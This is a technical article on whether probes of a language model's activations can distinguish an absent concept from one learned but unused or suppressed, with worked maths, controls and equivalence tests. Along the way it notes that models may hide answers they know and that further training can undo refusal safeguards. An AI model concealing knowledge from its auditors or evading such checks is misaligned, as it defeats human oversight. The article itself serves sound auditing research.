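# Whether probes can show that an AI model lacks a concept, as distinct from not using it

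## Concepts, probes, and the difference between lacking and not using

A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of examples chosen by its developer, and many developers deliberately leave some material out. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model whose weights anyone can download. Before training, automated filters removed "not safe for work" content, mostly sexual or graphic material. The passage describes a step in preparing the data rather than a test of the finished model, and filters make mistakes. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If only one token in a million came from material the filters missed, the model still trained on about 24 million tokens of it.

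Suppose someone tests such a model for weeks and never gets a sexual sentence out of it. The filtering may have worked, so that the model lacks the concept, or the model may have learned the concept anyway but not used it in its outputs. Either could be true of Beam, because Reflection also trained it, after the main run, to refuse harmful requests. A regulator would want to know which is true, since a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training of the open weights may bring out a concept the model has but doesn't express. Researchers have tried to separate the two cases with *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect a concept.

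Outputs alone can mislead. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) searched 300 ordinary outputs from three leading models for stories and solutions in which a problem goes away through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence, and found none. When the researchers asked for such content directly, the same models produced it in 80 to 87 per cent of trials. Asking was enough in that case, but a model that withholds an answer may keep withholding it when asked. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can give the same wrong reply.

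### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. It then revises the vectors in a series of stages called layers, and each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues studied in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

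Researchers can't see a concept by looking at a model's activations, so they start from labelled examples. For the concept of ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues used pairs of sentences with a similar structure. In one pair, the ambitious sentence has Jake announcing that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and the other has Sarah posting that she needs her followers to see something. With 11,854 such examples, researchers can test whether the activations for the ambitious sentences lie mostly to one side of the others. A *concept direction* is a direction in activation space along which inputs with the concept differ from inputs without it.

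There are two common ways to find one. The simpler, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) examine in *The Geometry of Truth*, is to average the activations of each class and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation for inputs with the concept and μ⁻ the mean for inputs without it. The other way is to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes activations and predicts whether the concept applies, while the model itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who gave the method its name, trained a separate probe at each layer and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

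p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training chooses the w and b that best fit the labelled examples. The weights w have as many entries as the activation, so they too are a direction.

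### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the concept is toxicity (hateful or abusive language). Toxic texts have a mean activation of (5, 3) and harmless texts have a mean of (1, 1), so the difference of means is (4, 2). The midpoint between the means, (3, 2), has a score of 4×3 + 2×2 = 16, which is a natural threshold. A new text with activation (4, 1) has a score of 4×4 + 2×1 = 18, so the classifier labels it toxic. Written as a probe with w = (4, 2) and b = −16, the classifier outputs σ(2), or about 0.88, for this text.

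But suppose the first number also tracks something else, such as how informal a text is. Within each class, the activations then vary more along the first number (variance 4) than along the second (variance 1), so a classifier does better if it relies less on the first. When the two numbers vary independently, the standard correction (linear discriminant analysis) divides each entry of the direction by the variance of the corresponding number, which gives (1, 2). On this direction the halfway point scores 7 and the new text scores 6, so the label changes to harmless, even though the model, the text and the two class means have not changed. The old and new directions are about 37 degrees apart.

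Marks and Tegmark note that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, also tilts its weights away from a second feature that overlaps with the one of interest. In their experiments on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as other probes and identified directions with more effect on the models' outputs. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained probe can separate the classes better where the means are a poor guide. So "the toxicity direction" of a model is always an estimate that depends on the method and the examples.

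### Decodable, learned, used, suppressed, absent

A concept is *decodable* when a probe of a stated kind predicts it from activations on held-out examples, which were not used to train the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues held out a fifth of their examples. At every layer of Llama-3-8B, their probes for ambition and three other concepts scored well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The probes did little better than guessing on the vectors that enter the first layer, where the last token does not yet carry any information about the rest of the sentence.

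A model has *learned* a concept when training gave it structure for that concept that an untrained or unexposed model does not have. A concept can be decodable without being learned, because a probe can sometimes succeed even on a network with random weights. If a model has not learned a concept, the concept is *absent*, even if a probe can decode it.

A model *uses* a concept on a stated task if changing its representation of the concept changes its behaviour on that task. A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model relies on the information the probe decodes, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's main limitations. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, reads a harassment report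 that quotes a toxic remark and continues with a harmless word such as "removed". They deleted the internal features that contributed to the toxicity probe's score but not to the choice of the next word. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. Deleting features that contributed to both changed the next word in 38 per cent of prompts. Much, but not all, of what made toxicity decodable was therefore unused in choosing the next word. The unused part might still matter on another task, such as judging whether the report contains abuse.

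A *suppressed* concept is one the model has learned but keeps out of its outputs because of later training or an instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, use the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. They excluded outputs that broke such an instruction and applied probes to the rest. The probes still scored the forbidden concept higher than on prompts that left it out altogether. At the layer with the largest effect, the score rose by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the probe used only the last token, and by 0.63 when it used an average over the whole text. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because an instruction not to mention knives contains the word "knives". The effect persisted when the instruction only described the concept indirectly, but a description also puts the concept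 into the input.

The table shows what each kind of evidence should look like in simple cases. A dagger marks the states that ordinary outputs cannot distinguish.

| State of the concept | Ordinary outputs | Linear probe | Changing the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and used on the task | Concept shows | Better than on a model that never met the concept | Behaviour on the task changes |
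| Learned, not used on the task | No sign † | Better than on a model that never met the concept | No change on this task, perhaps on another |
| Suppressed | No sign † | Better than on a model that never met the concept | Concept may return to the outputs |
| Absent | No sign † | No better than on a model that never met the concept, though perhaps better than chance | No more effect than a change along a random direction |

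The same concept can belong in two rows at once. For example, a model that detects sexual requests in order to refuse them uses the concept of sexual content when refusing but suppresses it in its writing.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provides direct evidence for the daggers in the last two rows. Kaleem built small language models whose state was known in advance. Some were never trained on a set of invented people and their birth cities. Others learned the cities and then went through further training that stopped them from answering, with their lower layers frozen so that the facts had to remain. Kaleem measured how well each test separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models' answers scored only 0.51 to 0.58, while probes and other internal tests scored 0.65 to 1.00. However, the models trained not to answer gave the right city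 a far lower probability than the never-taught models did. Someone with enough access to see those probabilities, and with a comparable never-taught model, can learn something that the answers do not reveal.

### Categories and stored facts

Probing for toxicity differs from probing for a person's birth city. Toxicity is a *category*, a concept whose presence one can judge from the input itself. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example, comparing models trained on filtered web text with models also trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Alain and Bengio's example is whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion. The answer is in the pixels, and the only difficulty is extracting it.

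A *stored fact* is an item of knowledge that the input does not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) represents such facts as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance France, capital, Paris. The question "What is the capital of France?" does not contain the word Paris, so a model that answers correctly has to draw on its training or guess. The input gives a probe at most hints about a stored fact, whereas every input contains the information needed to determine its category, which a probe might work out by combining things the model computes for other reasons.

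A model can also store a fact without producing it in 1,000 answers. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions, on subjects such as spouses and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. In 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9 per cent of the questions, a linear classifier working on the model's activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

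Some concepts fall between the two sorts. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. "True" looks like a category, but applying it can require facts that aren't in the sentence. To classify a sentence that places Chicago in Canada as false, a model must have learned where Chicago is.

### Three meanings of "lacks the concept"

A developer who says a model lacks a concept may be talking about the training text, the model itself, or what happens when someone trains the model further.

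A model can be said to lack a concept if it was never exposed to it in training. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes the ideal standard as a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the concept. This exclusion is hard to prove for anything people commonly write about, so the paper uses fictitious authors whom no earlier text could mention. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude a real subject, biology with possible weapons uses. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training run. A document that discussed the subject in other words would have passed the filter.

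As a claim about the model, "the model lacks the concept" means that it has learned no structure for that concept. Exposure during training does not settle whether this is true. A model may encounter a concept a few times and learn nothing of it, and a model that never saw pornography may still learn a good deal about sex from medicine, law and the news. The structure can also be partial. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked the stored biological facts but could use the same information when a prompt supplied it.

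In the remaining sense, a model lacks a concept if it does not quickly recover it after a little further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards. But relearning tests and probes for structure can lead to opposite conclusions. Kaleem found this with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. After some unlearning methods, probes for the birth cities did about as badly as on a never-taught model, yet the models relearned the cities much faster than a never-taught model did. Dingeto uses a different standard, counting knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light further training would.

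*Absent*, as defined earlier, refers to learned structure. A search of the training text, a short relearning run, and a probe can all give evidence about whether a concept is absent, but none of them measures that structure directly.

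## Theory: what a successful or failed probe can establish

A model computes its activations from the input and its fixed weights, so the activations can't hold any information about a text's toxicity that the text itself lacks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that this undermines the common description of a probe as measuring how much information the activations contain about a label. A model that has learned about toxicity and one with random weights get the same score by that measure.

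### Why information is the wrong measure

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, in bits, before anyone has seen the text. If half the texts in a collection are toxic, it is 1 bit. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the amount by which the uncertainty falls for someone who sees the activations R. According to a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on a text S can add to its information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). Suppose also that no two texts give the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activations to the text, which means that the model's computation has lost nothing, and I(T; R) = I(T; S).

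Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts give the same activations in BERT, an early language model from Google. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), under mild conditions, for the decoder-only design that most current language models share. Their theorem holds with probability one for a model with random starting weights, and still holds after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. Their algorithm recovered every 20-token prompt they tried, word for word, from the activations at a single layer of GPT-2.

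The proof covers untrained models, so the activations of a randomly initialized network contain all the information that makes a post toxic, as do those of a model trained on 4chan or on carefully filtered text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". They are right, but for a category such as toxicity, this is equally true of a model that lacks the concept. Showing that the activations contain the information therefore does not show that the model has learned the concept.

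### Ease of extraction

Models do differ in how much work it takes to extract the label. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for prompts. The activations determine the prompt uniquely, but computing it efficiently is difficult. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a way to measure how much information can be extracted with limited computation. In their example, an encrypted message has as much information, in the classical sense, about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

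Their measure starts from a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true label a low probability) that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality fails because a computation such as decryption can create usable information. Similarly, a model's layers can turn a list of tokens into activations from which a linear probe can read toxicity.

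Suppose again that half the test texts are toxic, so that guessing without the activations gives an average loss of 1 bit per text. If the best linear probe on a trained model has an average loss of 0.45 bits, the activations have 0.55 bits of linearly usable information. If the best linear probe on an untrained copy of the model has a loss of 0.60 bits, the copy's activations have 0.40 bits. Only the difference, 0.15 bits, is evidence that the model learned anything about toxicity in training. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this kind of difference. It trains one probe on a baseline representation together with the activations and another on the baseline alone, then compares their performance by subtracting one from the other.

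A claim about what a probe can extract holds only relative to the chosen V. Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information. That advice is self-defeating when the question is what a model has learned, because a stronger probe can do more of the computation itself, so its success depends less on the model. They acknowledged that ease of extraction might be the better target and suggested that later research should define it.

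Their experiments also show how far a real probe can fall short of the ideal one. They trained strong probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations identify the word and its context, so they have at least as much information about its part of speech as the word alone. Yet for Turkish the estimate from BERT was 0.13 bits lower, because the probe had too few examples to learn how to extract that information.

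### A random network can pass the test

An untrained network can create usable information too. For example, a concept might apply when the input, a single number x, is far from zero in either direction. No single threshold on x can detect this concept. But a layer with random weights computes many functions of x, some that increase as x rises above a certain point and others that increase as x falls below one. The sum of one function of each kind is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a linear probe on the layer's outputs succeeds. With enough of these random functions, a weighted sum can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input.

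In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) apply this classical result on random features to probes. They prove that if a random feature map is rich enough to express some quantities, a linear probe can read them out with arbitrarily small error, provided the map is wide enough. The width that guarantees this is proportional to the number of quantities and to the square of a measure of their complexity. Halving the permitted error doubles this width.

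They then tested how wide the network needs to be. In their simulation, two hidden coordinates, drawn at random from a square, pass through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and a small neural network receives the result. The forward R² is the share of the variance in the coordinates that a linear readout of the network's activations predicts. In a network with random weights, forward R² rose to nearly 1 by a width of about 100. From that width on, it did not distinguish the random network from one trained to report the coordinates.

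The coordinates of a square are far simpler than toxicity, and for a complicated concept the necessary width could exceed that of any real model. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed DINOv3, an image model whose activations have 768 numbers, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The trained model had an average forward R² of 0.88 and the untrained copy 0.33. However, when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, the untrained copy's score rose to 0.66. A tester who compares a trained model with a badly probed untrained one will therefore overestimate what training added. Control tasks, in which the probe predicts arbitrary labels, test for a different problem, which is that the probe has memorised its examples.

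### Three diagnostics, and what a low score rules out

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests, each measuring how close a model comes to what they call a linear world model, in which nearly all the variation in the activations is a linear function of a stated set of factors. At the opposite extreme, a linear probe can read the factors, but they account for little of the variation.

*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around. Instead of predicting the factors z from the activations f, the tester predicts the activations from the factors:

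R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

where W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants, and E denotes an average over inputs. Suppose one of an activation's 100 numbers equals the concept, the other 99 are unrelated to it, and all vary equally. A probe then reads the concept perfectly, with a forward R² of 1, but the reverse R² is only 1/100. In the simulation the random network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. A network trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, reached 0.99 at a width of 1,024.

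To measure *spectral concentration*, the tester takes the directions along which the activations vary most, as many as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance, and computes what share of their variation is linear in the factors. In the third test, *out-of-distribution generalisation*, the tester trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another. The DINOv3 test used the same scenes drawn in two visual styles. When a probe trained on one style predicted positions in the other, the correlation with the true positions averaged 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the untrained one.

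The last two tests separated the simulated networks less well as the networks got wider. The random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024. At large widths, its readout also came close to the trained network's on coordinates outside the range used to train the probe.

A low score on any of the three rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but the model may still have learned them in some other form, such as along a curve or in directions with little variance. In the simulation, a network trained without weight decay output the coordinates perfectly, so it had learned them, yet its reverse R² was 0.78, compared with 0.99 for the network trained with weight decay. On two standard sets of test images, readouts were better from trained models than from their untrained copies, but the trained models had lower reverse R².

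The limit is tighter for a single concept. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that reverse R² for one factor can't exceed the share of variance along the direction in which the activations vary most. A language model processing an abusive post also has to represent the post's grammar, topic and likely next word, so toxicity would probably score low even in a model that has learned it thoroughly. The diagnostics can support a claim that a model organises its activations around some factors, but they give almost no evidence that a concept is absent.

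### How a probe can fail on a learned concept

The opposite error is to train a probe, get a poor score, and conclude that the model has not learned a concept when it has. One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by means of directions that are not orthogonal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. Features are linearly *represented* if the activation is a sum of feature directions a_j, each multiplied by the strength z_j of that feature. They are linearly *accessible* if a linear probe can recover the strengths. A probe b_i for feature i gives

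ẑ_i = Σ_j z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

where ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ is the dot product of the probe with direction a_j. The sum includes every active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe. If the concept contributes 1, and 30 other active features each have an overlap of 0.05, their contributions can add up to 1.5 and drown it.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to keep such interference small for every possible combination of k active features out of m. The number grows roughly with k² for a linear readout, but only with about k log(m/k) for nonlinear methods. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096. Both estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they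 are a better guide to the size of the gap than to whether a real model has enough dimensions.

They also describe the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random and one asks only for success with high probability on a given combination, about k log m dimensions suffice for a linear readout as well. A tester usually cares about one concept, which makes the task easier still. By the inequality behind Vompa's proof, the chance that interference from k active features shifts one reading by more than ε in d dimensions is at most

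2 exp(−dε² / 2k)

With d = 4,096, k = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is about 1.2 per cent, so a concept that the model represents at full strength should survive superposition. But this result depends on the directions being random, and Vompa notes that related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions.

A weakly represented concept is much easier to miss. In the same setting, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the concept contributes only 0.1, a probe along exactly the right direction classifies 63 per cent of a balanced set of texts correctly. But the tester has to estimate that direction. With the difference of means and 1,000 examples of each class, the expected accuracy is about 53 per cent, which is easy to mistake for chance. With 100,000 examples of each class, it is about 61 per cent. A filtered model may represent a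 concept this weakly if a few examples of it got past the filters.

Superposition can also cause a probe to work on the tester's examples and fail elsewhere. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated features that occurred only in certain combinations when the probe was trained and in new combinations when it was tested. With up to 500 features, linear probes classified 83 per cent of the new cases correctly. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of features that could have produced each activation, classified 92 per cent correctly. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the two methods scored almost the same, at 95.8 and 95.6 per cent. Those tasks contained no deliberately new combinations, so they show only that linear probes perform about as well as sparse coding on familiar material.

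A concept may also have no single direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a non-linear decoder can recover. The best-known apparent case came from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Non-linear probes could recover which squares were black and which were white, but linear probes could not. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so a direction for "mine" points the wrong way for "black" on white's turns. The model did have a linear representation of the board, and the first linear probes failed because their labels were for a different concept.

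A more flexible probe reduces these risks, but it may compute the concept instead of reading it from the model, in which case its success is weak evidence that the model has the concept. The tester can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the concept and comparing the scores.

A probe's result also depends on the layer, as the ambition probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues showed, and on the token position. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found an extreme dependence on position in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each. Some models saw one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, and learned to recite the facts almost perfectly. They then tried to read a person's employer from the last layer of these models, using a nearly linear probe that combined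 a linear classifier with a small adjustment to the vectors that enter the model. Accuracy stayed around 2 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent from always guessing the most common answer, until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100 per cent. A tester who had probed only at the person's name would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know the employer.

### Stored facts

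By contrast, in models trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies of each person, probes could predict all six facts with almost 100 per cent accuracy at the first position tested, before the text had stated any of them. This is far stronger evidence of learning than a successful probe for toxicity could be.

Formally, the information-theoretic argument applies to facts as well. A question about someone's employer has one right answer, so the question determines the answer, and so do the activations of any model that processes the question. Even an untrained model "contains" the employer in this sense. But getting from the question to the answer requires knowing the fact, and no amount of computing power can replace that knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li assigned employers at random from a list of 263 and trained the probes on half the people. Knowing the employers of that half doesn't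 help predict the employers of the rest. A probe can memorise the answers it was trained on, and a wide random network would make that easy, but on its own it can only guess the others. If it does much better than guessing on people it was not trained on, the knowledge must come from the model.

The argument is weaker when answers can be guessed. In the biographies, a probe that had to name only the first token of a person's university could score 37 per cent by always giving the same answer, because many of the names share a first token. The city where a person works depended on the employer, and 13.7 per cent of the companies were in New York. A probe placed after the employer's name could also get the city from the company, even if the model had not linked the city to the person. Real facts come with many more such clues. A probe trained on the birthplaces of real people could learn that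 Italian surnames tend to go with Italian cities, and would then beat random guessing on people who were not in the model's training data. The right baseline is therefore the accuracy of the best guess from the question alone or, better, the score of the same probe on a model that was not trained on the facts.

A failed probe remains weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on a single biography of each person and another on five varied biographies of each. After further training on questions about half the people, the first model answered 9.7 per cent of questions about the others correctly, and the second answered 96.6 per cent. Yet the first model could recite facts that neither this further training nor a probe of its activations at the person's name could extract.

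### Arguing for absence with numbers

Suppose a probe for a concept scores 71 per cent on a filtered model and 70 per cent on a *reference model*, a comparable model known to have had no exposure to the concept. A standard significance test finds no reliable difference between the two scores. This does not prove that the filtered model lacks the concept, because a small or badly designed test would also find no difference if the model had learned it.

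The tester first needs a *positive control*, a concept that the filtered model is known to have, probed in the same way. Ideally, this concept is about as hard to detect as the one in question, and the reference model has encountered neither in training. If the probe for the control scores 82 per cent on the filtered model and 70 per cent on the reference model, the procedure can detect learning, at least for a concept of that kind. If it scored 70 per cent on both, the tester might have probed the wrong layer or used too few training examples, and the result for the category would be uninformative.

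Next, before looking at the results, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as negligible. One possible choice is a quarter of the control's 12-point effect, or 3 points. An *equivalence test* then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least 3 points in one direction or the other. The tester concludes that the models are equivalent only if the data reject both possibilities. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −3 and +3.

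If each model classifies its own n test texts, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

and the 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. The table applies this to the same observed difference of 1 point.

| Test texts per model | Standard error | 90 per cent interval | Significant difference at 5 per cent? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
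|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.2 points | −4.3 to 6.3 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 1.0 points | −0.7 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

No sample is large enough to show a difference of exactly zero, so the tester sets a margin, here 3 points. With 400 texts, the filtered model could be 6 points better than the reference model, which is half the effect of the positive control. The interval is wider than the margins, so no result near 70 per cent could have shown equivalence. With 4,000 texts, two identical models would pass about 80 per cent of the time, the statistical power researchers commonly aim for. With 40,000, the difference is almost certainly real but smaller than the margin. The filtered model seems to have learned a trace of the concept, and whether that matters depends on how the tester justified the margin.

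A real audit would need more data than this, because a concept may be readable at only one layer and the tester should therefore show equivalence at every layer. With about 9,000 texts per model, two identical 32-layer models are guaranteed to pass at every layer at least 80 per cent of the time.

Testing on more texts does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights will get somewhat different probe scores. If these scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for 4,000 texts widens from [−0.7, 2.7] to [−3.9, 5.9], and the filtered model no longer passes. Averaging over many reference models removes the variation they contribute, but the filtered model's own standard deviation of 2 points remains, and that alone makes the interval too wide for a 3-point margin. The tester would then have to accept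 a larger margin, which supports only a weaker claim of absence.

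## Control experiments on probes

An equivalence test is only as reliable as the two scores it compares, and a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. It may memorise its training examples, use features that a network with random weights would also provide, or detect another property that tends to accompany the concept. Most of the controls for these errors date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers used probes to find out what language models had learned about grammar. Later studies have adapted these controls to newer models and found that some of the controls are flawed.

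### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels that it can learn only by memorising them. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it had that tag in every sentence. They then trained a second probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags instead of the real ones, and tested both probes on new sentences.

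No rule links the random tags to each other, so the second probe can get a word right only by recognising it and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang named the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent with the real tags and 71.2 per cent with the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags but also 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because the network can memorise random tags so well, its success on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

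Selectivity also distinguished ELMo from an untrained network. The linear probe scored almost the same on the real tags for ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) and for a network with random weights (96.3 per cent), but on the random tags it scored 65.2 per cent for ELMo's layer and 75.7 per cent for the untrained network. Because individual words were harder to recognise in the trained layer, Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe there was relying on something other than word identity.

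Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task barely resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. They also questioned why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. Their alternative keeps the real labels and instead removes information from the activations. For example, they compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context. Belinkov reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

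A more serious problem is the assumption that a probe's score on random labels depends only on the probe's own abilities. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a learned prompt, which is a series of trained vectors placed before the input so that the model itself outputs the tag.

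| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three probes did much worse on the random tags when GPT-2's weights were random too, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. The two controls also rank the probes differently. The learned prompt has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns much of the task itself. But on the random network it hardly beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 per cent).

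The random network made random tags easier to learn in ELMo's case but harder in GPT-2's. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang fed their random network the word vectors from the trained ELMo, whereas Li and colleagues reset all the weights. Whatever the reason, two models that both lack a concept can differ in selectivity because words are easier to recognise in one of them.

Low selectivity is poor evidence that a concept is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) measured selectivity at 19 checkpoints during the training of two small Pythia models. Selectivity rose with training for two grammatical properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's structure. It stayed below zero for both, meaning that the probes did better on arbitrary labels than on the real ones,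 but the rise suggests that the models were learning something about both properties.

Control tasks of this kind suit labels attached to single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Toxicity is a property of whole texts, so anyone testing a toxicity probe has to work out which shortcut it might take and build a control for that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels.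 *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count characters, argues that memorising words does not help in that case and omits control tasks.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that looks more useful for toxicity, a classifier trained on short sequences of letters from the text without access to the model. If this classifier recognised 90 per cent of abusive posts and a probe recognised 91 per cent, the probe's result would be weak evidence that the model had contributed anything.

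### Untrained networks

In theory, a probe can decode a concept from a network with random weights, and language researchers soon found this in practice. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. When trained on all the labelled data, probes on an untrained LSTM came within 3 points of probes on the best trained one for parts of speech, and within 8 points for a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels. With 1 per cent of the data, probes on the untrained LSTM did worse than those on every trained one, and worse than simply giving each word its most frequent label.

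Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words. Their finding that the untrained LSTM preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one supports this. A tester could therefore limit memorising by giving the probe few examples. But a probe needs many examples to find a weakly represented concept, as the calculation for superposition showed. It therefore seems safer to report scores at several training set sizes, for both the model under test and the comparison model.

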